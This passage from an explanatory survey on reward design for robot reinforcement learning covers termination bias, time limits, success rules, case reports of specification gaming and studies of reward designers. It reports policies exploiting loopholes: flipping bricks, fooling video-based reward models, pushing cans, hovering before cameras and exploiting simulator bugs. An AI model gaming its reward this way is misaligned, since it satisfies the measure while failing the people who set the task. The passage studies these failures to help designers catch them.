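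They also froze the classifier at 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward, which contained no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, a policy trained on this constant reward still scored about 1,000. That was a third of the expert's score and better than copying the demonstrations directly. Hopper's benchmark score includes 1 point for each step upright, and episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a policy could have reached that score by standing still. On a simulated Kuka arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

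Kostrikov and colleagues added an artificial state that the robot enters when an episode ends, and let the classifier learn a reward for that state too. The arm then learned quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias. It argues that this remedy can fail when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them are successes. Every ending leads to the same artificial state, so the robot gets the same reward after a fall as after finishing the task.

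*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the illustration into a pair of tests. In both, the policy can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. The researchers ran three implementations of one imitation algorithm, averaging over 15 random seeds. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. A benchmark of only walking tasks, where longer episodes are usually better, could have overstated the skill of the first two.

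### Keeping the total positive

People who write rewards for legged robots tend to run into termination bias. They add penalties for torque, jerky motion and collisions, the total reward drops below zero, and the robot can then avoid further penalties by falling, which ends the episode. In *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) trained the walking exoskeleton Atalante to recover from pushes. They warn that the reward must always be positive because otherwise the policy tends to learn to end episodes early, but they make this point only as a remark and don't test it in an experiment.

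The usual precaution is a survival bonus, a constant reward for every step before termination. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, use one when training Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoids and the smaller Unitree G1. The bonus is meant to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

Another precaution is to clip negative reward totals to zero. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds up nine weighted terms, several of them penalties, and resets the robot when its base touches the ground. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework based on the same team's code, has a clipping option named only_positive_rewards, which its settings page, *legged robot config*, shows is on by default.

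If each step's reward is clipped at zero, the policy can no longer gain by crashing to avoid later penalties. But further penalties have no effect once a step's total is below zero, so steps that would have scored −0.5 and −5 both score 0. Clipping can also favor violent motion. Suppose a movement earns 1 point on each of two steps and incurs 1.5 points of penalties in all. If the penalties are spread evenly, each step scores 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If a hard jerk puts all the penalties on one step, that step scores 0 and the other scores 1, for a total of 1.

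*An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) gives each step a reward of 1 inside a permitted region and 0 outside it, then multiplies that reward by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the robot uses more energy. Other designs subtract a penalty for energy use instead. With multiplication, wasteful motion lowers the reward but never makes it negative.

A survival bonus can also be too large. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged simulated walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, ten times each, and tested all the policies without the bonus. The default bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the walker learned only to fall forward, which earns a little reward for speed. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance without taking a step.

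A simple model reproduces this pattern. Let the bonus be $b$, let walking earn an extra $v$ per step, and let $q$ be the chance that a walking robot falls on any one step. Standing still is worth $b/(1-\gamma)$, and walking is worth $(b+v)/(1-\gamma(1-q))$. With γ = 0.99, walking is better only if

$$q < \frac{v}{99\,b}$$

If $v$ is 1 and the bonus is 1, walking is worthwhile only if the robot falls less than about once in 100 steps. With a bonus of 5, it must fall less than about once in 500 steps, which a robot just learning to walk cannot manage. With no bonus, walking is worthwhile at any risk of falling.

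The way the policy controls the joints also matters. When the policy sets target angles and a lower-level controller holds the joints there, one fixed set of targets can keep the robot standing and collecting the bonus. Reda and colleagues found this problem worst in the two-legged walker and overcame it by first training from a wider range of starting poses.

### When the clock runs out

Learning code has to treat a time-out differently from a true termination, as Gymnasium's guide advises. Most algorithms keep an estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the return to expect from state $s$ onwards, and after each step they move it towards a target $y$. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give this target for tasks in which the limit is only a convenience of training:

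$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true termination}\\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time-out}\end{cases}$$

If a robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright and could do so forever, its state is worth 100 with γ = 0.99. The correct target at a time-out is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but code that treats the time-out as a fall sets it to 1. The same posture then has a target of 100 in the middle of an episode and 1 at the end, and the estimate settles somewhere between them. The problem gets worse as the robot improves, because a better robot reaches the time limit more often. Pardo and colleagues give this as the reason standard training on several walking tasks started well and then levelled off.

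If the limit is part of the task, the target at the time-out is $r$ alone, but the policy must observe how much time is left. In their smallest example, a jump earns the agent 1 point but lands it in a trap, where it loses 1 point on every later step, so the best time to jump is the last step. A policy that can't observe the time left can't identify that step, so its best option is never to jump.

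Letting Hopper observe the time had a similar result. Trained on 300-step episodes, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. This is a good solution if the task is described as "get as far as you can in 300 steps", but if the description is "hop forward", it is reward hacking that the time limit made possible.

Correct handling can improve results greatly. Pardo and colleagues used the target above to train Hopper on episodes of only 200 steps, and it then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, they trained on 50 steps and tested on 1,000, and correct handling performed much better. It also helps algorithms that learn from a store of past experience. In a grid world where a larger store had badly slowed learning, the size of the store then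 had almost no effect. Reda and colleagues later found significant gains with a different algorithm, especially for the four-legged Ant and the runner HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily. These results all come from simulation, but the error is in the arithmetic, so using a real robot would not remove it.

When episodes have a fixed length, a robot can't avoid penalties by ending an episode early, but discounting can still make it wait. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) gives the task reward only at the end of the episode and applies penalties throughout, which are larger while the robot walks. Discounting makes later penalties count for less, so the best policy delays walking for as long as it can. To counter this, the paper adds a penalty for stalling away from the target.

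### What should happen on success

A designer also has to decide whether success ends the episode. It can end at the first successful state, it can end once that state has lasted for some time, or it can continue and keep paying. In the cube task, a gripper holding the cube earns about 2 points per step just outside the 2.5 cm tolerance and 3 points inside it. With γ = 0.99, and a time limit that the learning code treats as external, the choices compare as follows:

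| When the cube reaches the marker | Best policy without a success bonus | One-time bonus needed to make finishing better |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode at once | Hold the cube just outside the tolerance | About 197 |
| End after 100 steps in place | Hold for 99 steps, dip for one, repeat | About 295 |
| Continue and keep paying | Hold the cube at the marker | None |

The first figure is the value of hovering forever, 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, minus the 3 points given for the successful step. In the second row, the 99-step hold, otherwise a flaw that training barely discourages, becomes the best available behaviour because the hundredth step would cut off further reward. ARCHIE's terminal reward is one way to provide a large enough bonus.

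*AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer et al., 2025), a benchmark for controlling many different robot bodies, uses two of these rules and explains why. In its pushing task, a block has to cross a line. The episode ends when it does, and the robot gets a single point for success. At each earlier step, the robot loses points in proportion to the block's remaining distance. This penalty encourages speed, and the robot can't avoid it by failing early, because only success ends the episode before the time limit. In the reaching task, the hand has to arrive at a point in space. An arm often arrives with some speed left and can't stop at once, so the episode runs for a fixed time and the robot gets 1 point for every step near the target. If the episode ended on arrival, a hand that was only passing through would count as a success, which is the kind of transient success that auditors look for.

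Continuing an episode after the robot succeeds also has drawbacks. It uses simulation time on robots that have already finished. Parakh and colleagues also report that rewards rise sharply once the hand learns to stay at the goal, which disrupts the value estimates, and they had to compress the scale of the returns to keep training stable. The designer must also specify what the robot should do after it arrives. *Robust Robot Walker* (2024), which trains a four-legged robot to cross small obstacles it can detect only by touch, adds a reward for standing still near the goal because the policy has to run stably for a long time on the real robot.

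Requiring the state to last is closest to what the cube's designer wants, and it works well as an evaluation test. But it is the most awkward termination rule, because it needs the largest bonus and a counter that the policy can observe. The cube task avoids both by continuing to give reward after the state is reached in training and applying the two-second test only in evaluation.

### Ending episodes on purpose

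Ending an episode forfeits future reward, so a designer can also use termination to forbid things. A robot that earns $r$ points per step with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 loses about $99r$ by breaking a rule that ends the episode. This loss grows as the robot gets better at its task. The rule therefore does little to deter the robot early in training, when $r$ is close to zero, and nothing while clipping holds the reward at zero.

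Duburcq and colleagues use such rules for Atalante, a robot that carries a person who can't walk unaided. During training, the simulator pushes the pelvis with up to 800 newtons every few seconds. An episode ends if the pelvis drops below 30 cm or tilts too far, if the feet come within 2 cm of each other, if a joint hits its mechanical stop at more than 0.6 radians per second, or if the robot drifts too far within 20 seconds. The joint rule bans only hard impacts because banning all contact with the stops would have left such wide safety margins that the robot could no longer save itself from some falls.

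They also used termination to make the robot return to its normal posture soon after a push. Rewarding that posture had not worked, because a policy got more reward in the long run by staying braced for the next push, so they ended the episode if the return was slow. The trained policy worked on the real exoskeleton with different users. They add that such rules do not replace strict safety guarantees while the machine is running. The arithmetic supports this, because a policy will still take a small chance of losing 99*r* if the gain is large enough.

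The same rules also narrow the search. A robot lying on its back produces little useful experience for learning to walk, so resetting it saves computation. Zhang and colleagues end episodes for this reason when contact forces are too high, when the robot hits itself, or when its torso strays too far from recorded human motion. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* uses a stricter rule, ending the episode whenever the robot's centre of mass leaves a band around a reference path. This excludes every solution outside the band, including any better ones, and gives the policy no practice in recovering after it leaves the band.

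Some designers directly reward or penalize how an episode ends. *Whleaper* (2025), on a two-legged robot with wheels, sets large negative rewards for termination and for reaching joint limits, so that training quickly settles on a balanced posture. In the first stage of training, *Two-Stage Learning of Highly Dynamic Motions with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds* (2023) gives jumping robots no reward until the episode ends. At that point it adds a bonus if the robot lasted the full time and a penalty if it did not. Because no reward builds up during the episode, the policy cannot gain by prolonging or shortening it for its own sake. This gives up the guidance that shaping provides, but the designers could do without it because they used an evolutionary search that works with rare rewards.

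An ordinary termination rule treats slight and gross violations alike. *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", reduces all future reward as though the episode had ended with a probability δ that grows with the size of the violation, so the discount for that step becomes γ(1 − δ). If a robot earns 1 point a step and γ = 0.99, a single violation with δ = 0.1 lowers the value of its future reward from 99 points to 89. Repeating that violation on every step lowers its total value from 100 points to about 9. The episode itself can continue, so the policy still gets experience of recovering.

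### When a person ends the episode

All these rules assume that the designer can write down when to stop. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, consider a person who watches and stops the robot when they have seen enough, such as a passenger in a self-driving car. The algorithm observes only when the person intervened. In their model, every action in every state has a hidden cost $c$, the costs add up, and the chance of a stop at step $h$ is

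$$p_h = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(b - \sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t\bigr)}$$

where $b$ measures the person's patience. With $b = 5$, the chance is 0.7 per cent per step while the total cost is zero and 50 per cent once it reaches 5. Costs can be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

The method estimates the costs that best explain when the person did and did not intervene. Every step without a stop is also evidence, so the method can assign costs to individual actions and not only to whole trips. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated cost shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the algorithm has seen that action in that state. Learning is slowest when a stop is almost certain or almost impossible, because one more mistake then hardly changes the chance of a stop. Their practical version trains several neural networks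 to estimate the costs, gives the policy the running total as an extra observation, and discounts future reward by the estimated chance of a stop. It did significantly better than a fixed penalty for being stopped in small video games and a driving game, including a test with stops recorded from people.

Letting a person stop the robot recovers some of what a written task leaves out, but only the part that makes someone intervene. The policy still maximises the original reward for as long as the person lets it run. If an annoying manoeuvre earns enough reward, the best policy will carry it out despite the higher chance of being stopped.

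## Case reports of robots that met the specification and missed the intent

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) counted about 60 cases of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, many of them from simulated robots. The most useful reports give the exact measure used to score the behavior, because it shows which part of the task specification failed and what might fix it.

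### Loopholes in the score

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, in which a simulated arm was trained to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another within 7.5 seconds. The published reward includes 0.125 per step for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for a finished stack. The code counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick", according to the paper. An early version of the reward measured this height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

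Krakovna and colleagues identify the measured point as the brick's underside, which ends up on top after a flip. They suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. Those conditions would repair a faulty test for a finished stack, but in Popov's account the fault was in the grasping term, a shaping reward, and measuring from the right point would have been enough to fix it.

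Popov and colleagues also trained an arm that grasped the brick but never stacked it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. Training had got stuck on a poor solution rather than exposed a loophole in the reward. With the published weights, holding the brick for all 150 steps returns at most 37.5, while policies that stack reliably return more than 100. Training got past grasping only when the reward included a further term that rises as the held brick nears its place on the other brick. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

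Evolutionary searches, which breed new designs from the highest-scoring ones, find loopholes too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use them. In 1994, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could travel over land, and scored each one by its average ground speed over ten seconds. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep going. A toppling column moves its centre sideways by about half its height, so taller bodies scored higher. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

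Peter Krcah later wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Typical jumpers were about 15 cm tall and rose about 7 cm, so a motionless column twice their height would have scored about the same. Some runs did produce tall static towers. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. The search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off and turned upside down as it fell, so that its foot ended up high in the air. It scored nearly ten times as much as the real jumpers. Both designs would have scored almost nothing if he had measured how far the centre of gravity rose above its starting height.

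*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list behind Krakovna's count, has similar cases from reinforcement learning. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stayed beside it and vibrated, which is the same kind of mistake as the circling bicycle's. A pancake-making robot from 2018 threw the pancake as high as it could, because it was scored on how long the pancake stayed off the ground. A four-legged robot that had to carry a ball on its back dropped the ball into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor. A termination rule that checks only whether the ball has hit the floor would allow this.

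### Judging success from pictures

Some designers train a model to judge the robot instead of writing a measure themselves. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people watched videos of a simulated hand, and a model trained on their feedback supplied the reward. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp. Krakovna and colleagues write that additional feedback can correct errors in a learned reward. Here, more feedback based on the same camera view would probably have repeated the error, while a second viewpoint would have exposed it.

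Such mistakes can come from a trained model without any human error. In a 2019 case on the list, an arm had to push a green object onto a red marker, and the reward came from a classifier trained on images of the finished task. The arm found a way of moving that raised the classifier's output to 1.0 while the object stayed off the marker. The training images included no failures of that type.

The most thorough report of this problem, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested Robometer and RoboReward-8B, two general-purpose models that score a video of a robot against an instruction. The task was to open a middle drawer by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already partly open. Robometer received eight frames per attempt, and its estimated probability of success was the reward. The researchers read the true outcome from the simulator and counted a wrong-drawer failure when the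 task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion, read from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered video | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. A designer who monitored only the success rate would have seen it improve. Checking Robometer's overall accuracy would not have helped much either. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, but higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The overall figure was high because most failures made so little progress that they were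 easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy. If all attempts with outcome $o$ get the same score $s(o)$, the best policy produces that outcome with probability

$$p(o) \propto p_0(o)\, e^{s(o)/\beta}$$

where $p_0(o)$ is its starting probability and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.6, other failures score 0.1, and β is 0.5. From the starting rates above, successes rise to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures to 25 per cent, both at the expense of the other failures. An outcome can therefore become more common without outscoring success. It only has to outscore the attempts it replaces.

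The fix was to re-render each attempt with every object not named in the instruction returned to its starting position, and to score the new video. Opening the upper drawer then adds nothing to the score. This is easy in a simulator because it stores every object's position.

### A shortcut the authors welcomed

Many newer robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They learn by copying demonstrations, and some projects then train them further with reinforcement learning. According to *PolicyTrim* (2026), which presents a method for making these models faster, all existing work that fine-tunes them with the GRPO algorithm uses a binary reward for success. This avoids errors in designing a shaped reward, but the behaviour then depends on what the success checker accepts.

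*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) reports a case from the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, in which one such model had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration the arm grasped the can, carried it over and set it down. After reinforcement learning, the arm pushed the can into place instead. It also pushed objects when the task was to place one to the left or right of another. The success rate rose from 28 to 61 per cent on the can task and from 29 to 38 per cent on placing to the right.

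The paper calls this behaviour "pushcut" and presents it as a more efficient solution, so it offers no fix. It compares pushcut to the "Aha Moment" in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning. But a binary reward is the same for slow and fast successes, so pushing probably spread because it succeeded more often. The training also left out the usual penalty for departing from the starting policy, so nothing in the objective favoured the demonstrated grasp. *PolicyTrim* adds a reward for finishing in fewer steps, which would directly encourage such shortcuts.

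Whether pushcut is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. "Move the can" seems to permit pushing, but "Place A to the right of B" is less clear. If the real can were open and full, most people would want the arm to lift it. The checker would return the same answer in all of these cases.

Lehman and colleagues describe another surprising solution that the researchers accepted. In 2015, Antoine Cully's team searched for the fastest gait of a six-legged robot for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, to give a damaged robot alternatives to try. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground throughout. The search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The flip did not count because the measure ignored the first few tenths of a second, an exclusion much like Sims's repair. Krakovna and colleagues put such solutions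 on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and acknowledge that there is no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the undesirable.

### Errors in the simulated physics

The behaviours described so far do not depend on a faulty simulator. A tall column really does fall over, and a real can slides when an arm pushes it. Each shows a specification gap that would remain if the physics were perfect. Other high-scoring behaviours would disappear if someone corrected the physics:

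| Intended task | What the search found | Error in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming (Sims) | Rapid twitching of small body parts | Errors in the motion calculation built up at high speed |
| Jumping (Sims) | Knocking two body parts together at the corners | The collision code threw the creature into the air |
| Crawling with a soft body (Cheney and colleagues) | A tiny body that vibrated across the floor | The body sank into the floor between time steps |
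| Stopping an aircraft on a carrier (Feldt) | An enormous braking force | The number overflowed, and the program recorded a force of zero |

All four cases come from Lehman and colleagues. The soft-bodied creatures exploited a rule meant to save computation. The simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells were already inside the floor before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells out, which gave the creatures energy they had not generated themselves. The researchers added damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

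Krakovna and colleagues count these cases as misspecification too, citing a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the world that the designer never thought to check, and that a designer of real systems can make the same mistake. That is a fair reason to list both types together, but the distinction still matters in practice. On a real robot, a policy that relies on false physics usually just fails, whereas a policy that learned the wrong task can still carry it out. When Luo and colleagues ran their drawer policies on a real arm, the one trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24 per cent of trials, compared with 8 per cent for the starting policy.

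*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports failures of this second type in multi-fingered robot hands. Policies often exploited unrealistic friction in the simulator and then did badly on real hands. The paper calls this reward hacking, although the error was in the physics. To fix it, the researchers turned the simulated hand palm up and dropped objects into it, leaving the friction and the score unchanged. The policy learned to catch and hold the objects without the fumbling before a grasp, which was where the exploits arose.

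### The arm that moved the table

Sometimes it is unclear whether the specification or the simulator is at fault. In 2018, a user of OpenAI's simulated task FetchPush reported that an arm trained to slide a block to a target on a table had moved the table instead. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* gives the default reward for these tasks as −1 until the goal is reached, within some tolerance, and 0 after that. The Farama Foundation's documentation defines the goal as three coordinates for the block's final position. A block that rides to those coordinates on a moving table meets this goal.

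This failure could be blamed on either the simulator or the measure of success. The table was supposed to be a fixed surface, and nobody had fixed it in place. But the measure leaves out the table, so an arm that shoved a light real table to bring the block to the right coordinates would also succeed. Simulating the physics perfectly wouldn't settle which is at fault, because the result would depend on how heavy the table should be and whether it is bolted down, which neither the reward nor the goal coordinates specify.

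A designer could fix this by anchoring the table or by measuring the block's position relative to the table. Anchoring is safer, because the arm could still satisfy the relative measure by jerking the table so that the block slides across it.

The disabled gripper in Lehman's collection is also ambiguous. Researchers had locked a simulated gripper shut to see where an arm could push a small box without grasping it. The search found a way to strike the box that forced the fingers open and wedged the box between them. Lehman and colleagues list this among the cases that exposed bugs, but a real gripper with a weak motor might give way too.

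### From single cases to frequencies

One well-documented case is enough to disprove an assumption, such as that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper. A successful repair is also evidence of what caused the failure. For example, after Sims corrected the errors in his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed physical laws.

The collections can't show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists, chose from 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as "greatest hits". The post that introduced Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", which would probably exclude Popov's arm that held its brick and never stacked it. Neither collection counts the training runs in which nothing strange happened. Many failures are also missing because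 researchers usually fix the fault without publishing it. Lehman and colleagues think misspecified measures are probably the most common source of surprise for people who use digital evolution, but this is a judgment about surprises and not a failure rate.

Details can also change as a story spreads. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the bicycle as circling the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm reported that it circled the starting point.

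Luo and colleagues did measure rates, with repeated training runs and a comparison group trained on the true outcome. But their figures apply to scenes chosen to contain a decoy object, and small changes to a scene greatly affected the results. In a second task, the arm had to stack a target cube that had a decoy beside it. Training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 per cent in one arrangement, but eliminated that failure in the other two.

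## Studies of people who design rewards

Case reports cover only the faults that somebody noticed and published. To learn how faults get into rewards, researchers have surveyed designers, watched them work and checked the rewards in their papers. Nearly all of these designers worked by trial and error, and many of their rewards favoured behaviour that nobody would want.

### What designers report

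*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that searches for rewards with language models, states that 92 per cent of practitioners tune rewards by hand and 89 per cent report suboptimal rewards. It attributes these figures to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), whose appendix contains a survey of 24 people. The respondents worked at the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies or at two US research universities. All had designed a reward in the year before the survey, and half had designed their most recent one for a robotics task.

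Of the 24 people, 22 (92 per cent) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. They were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 73 to 99 per cent.

The 89 per cent figure is less reliable because it presumably counts answers instead of people. The survey asked whether people had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and they could choose several answers. Thirteen had changed the reward because performance levelled off too low, 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason, 7 had closed a loophole that the agent was exploiting, and 4 answered no. Of these 35 answers, 31 (89 per cent) were some form of yes. At most 20 of the 24 people (83 per cent) saw suboptimal behaviour, and the reward wasn't always the cause.

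The seven loopholes suggest that about three in ten of the 24 designers had run into reward hacking, not counting any loopholes they missed. Eighteen designers judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, and only two scored example attempts.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

For their main study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with reinforcement learning experience from four US universities: a postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could and received $40, with a possible $10 bonus.

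The task was a shorter version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid world. The agent again scores 1 for each step without hunger and can't eat while thirsty, but it lives for only 200 steps. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and after a drink there is a 10 per cent chance per step of becoming thirsty again. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The screen plotted the true score as the agent trained. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, but 97 per cent of participants still shaped the reward. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average.

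A reward is an *invalid task specification* if the best policy under that reward does worse at the real task than the best policy under the true score. Booth and colleagues computed these best policies directly, so a poor learning algorithm couldn't affect the result. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 5 were invalid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, and 16 (53 per cent) were invalid when they were in opposite corners.

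One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that quenching thirst mattered more than eating, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. For a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps away, and the agent sets out after a drink and turns back whenever it becomes thirsty. On average it walks about six steps out at 0.3 each, eats for about four steps at 1 each, and walks six steps back at −1 each. The trip returns about −0.4, while drinking for the same 16 steps can return up to 4.8.

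In the recorded sessions, 83 per cent of participants chose rewards this way, by weighing how good each state was. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state. The reward failed in the opposite-corners layout for that reason.

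Validity concerns the best policy under a reward, and training may stop at a different policy that happens to do the task well, so the 53 per cent isn't the share of trained agents that failed. The study also had no comparison group using another method, so it can't show that trial and error caused the mistakes. The participants were mostly students with an hour to spend on an unfamiliar problem, and the first 12 struggled so much on a six-by-six grid that the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four one. On the other hand, a robot's designer has to choose far more than the four numbers these participants chose, and seldom has the true score on the screen as they did.

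### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also asked whether designers *overfit* their rewards, meaning that they choose a reward that works with one algorithm or group of settings but does worse than an alternative across a wider range. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with at least one of the algorithms, an earlier reward beat the submitted one by a margin of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four extra steps without hunger per episode.

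Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layout, 15 (68 per cent) overfit by this measure. One of the 22 had tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with an algorithm called DDQN, then submitted one that scored about 1,000 with it.

This measure is generous because a submitted reward counts if it loses with one algorithm, even if it is better with the other two. When Booth and colleagues averaged over all three algorithms instead, the share fell to 11 of 24, or 46 per cent. Neither figure takes account of the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen, so a submitted reward that did badly might have been overfitted to the participant's own setup or might just have been a poor choice.

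Booth and colleagues got firmer evidence from a larger computer experiment. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents earned during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, which means the rankings agreed on about 53 or 54 per cent of pairs, barely more than chance. Changing the learning rate gave a tau of 0.11. For 107 rewards that participants had written, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 when the rankings came from different algorithms.

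Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so part of its effect is not overfitting in the usual sense. But changing the learning rate, which does not affect which policy is best, altered the ranking of rewards almost as much. A designer who picks a reward because it trained well has therefore learned little about how well it would work with other settings.

### Published rewards for simulated driving

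People may design worse rewards in an hour in a laboratory than they would in a research project. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) instead examined 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten of these papers closely, writing to their authors for missing details, and devised eight sanity checks for rewards that need no training run.

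| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is there shaping without a guarantee that it is safe? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; of the 8 studied closely, none gave a guarantee |
| Does the reward prefer a crash to staying parked? | Yes in 7 of 9 |
| Does it tolerate too many crashes? | Yes in 9 of 9 |
| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | One known case, a car that always kept to the centre of the track |
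| Does it leave out something that matters? | Yes in 10 of 10 |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No tally |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Does the paper omit part of the task definition? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

The count of omissions comes from the 2023 journal version of *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, which calls the exercise highly subjective. The count depends on the researchers' own list of what matters in driving, such as fuel use and passenger comfort.

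For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking place. The original reward for the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes earns about 501 points and the parked car earns 0. The crash ends the episode and forfeits the second half of the route, but the points already earned far outweigh the penalties. One of the seven rewards that failed this check came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less. Without that reward, six of eight failed.

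### The crash rate at which driving and parking are equal

A reward can pass that test and still be reckless. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Let $G$ be the return of each outcome and $p$ the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and parking are worth the same when

$$G_{\text{park}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

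which rearranges to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{park}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{park}}}$$

The left-hand side is the number of successful trips per crash at this *indifference point*.

One of the two rewards that preferred parking to a certain crash was for crossing a junction. It gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes four seconds, and the time limit is 20 seconds. The returns, without discounting, are:

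- Success: 20 steps at −0.01, plus 1, or 0.8.
- Crash halfway: 10 steps at −0.01, minus 10, or −10.1.
- Staying put: 100 steps at −0.01, or −1.

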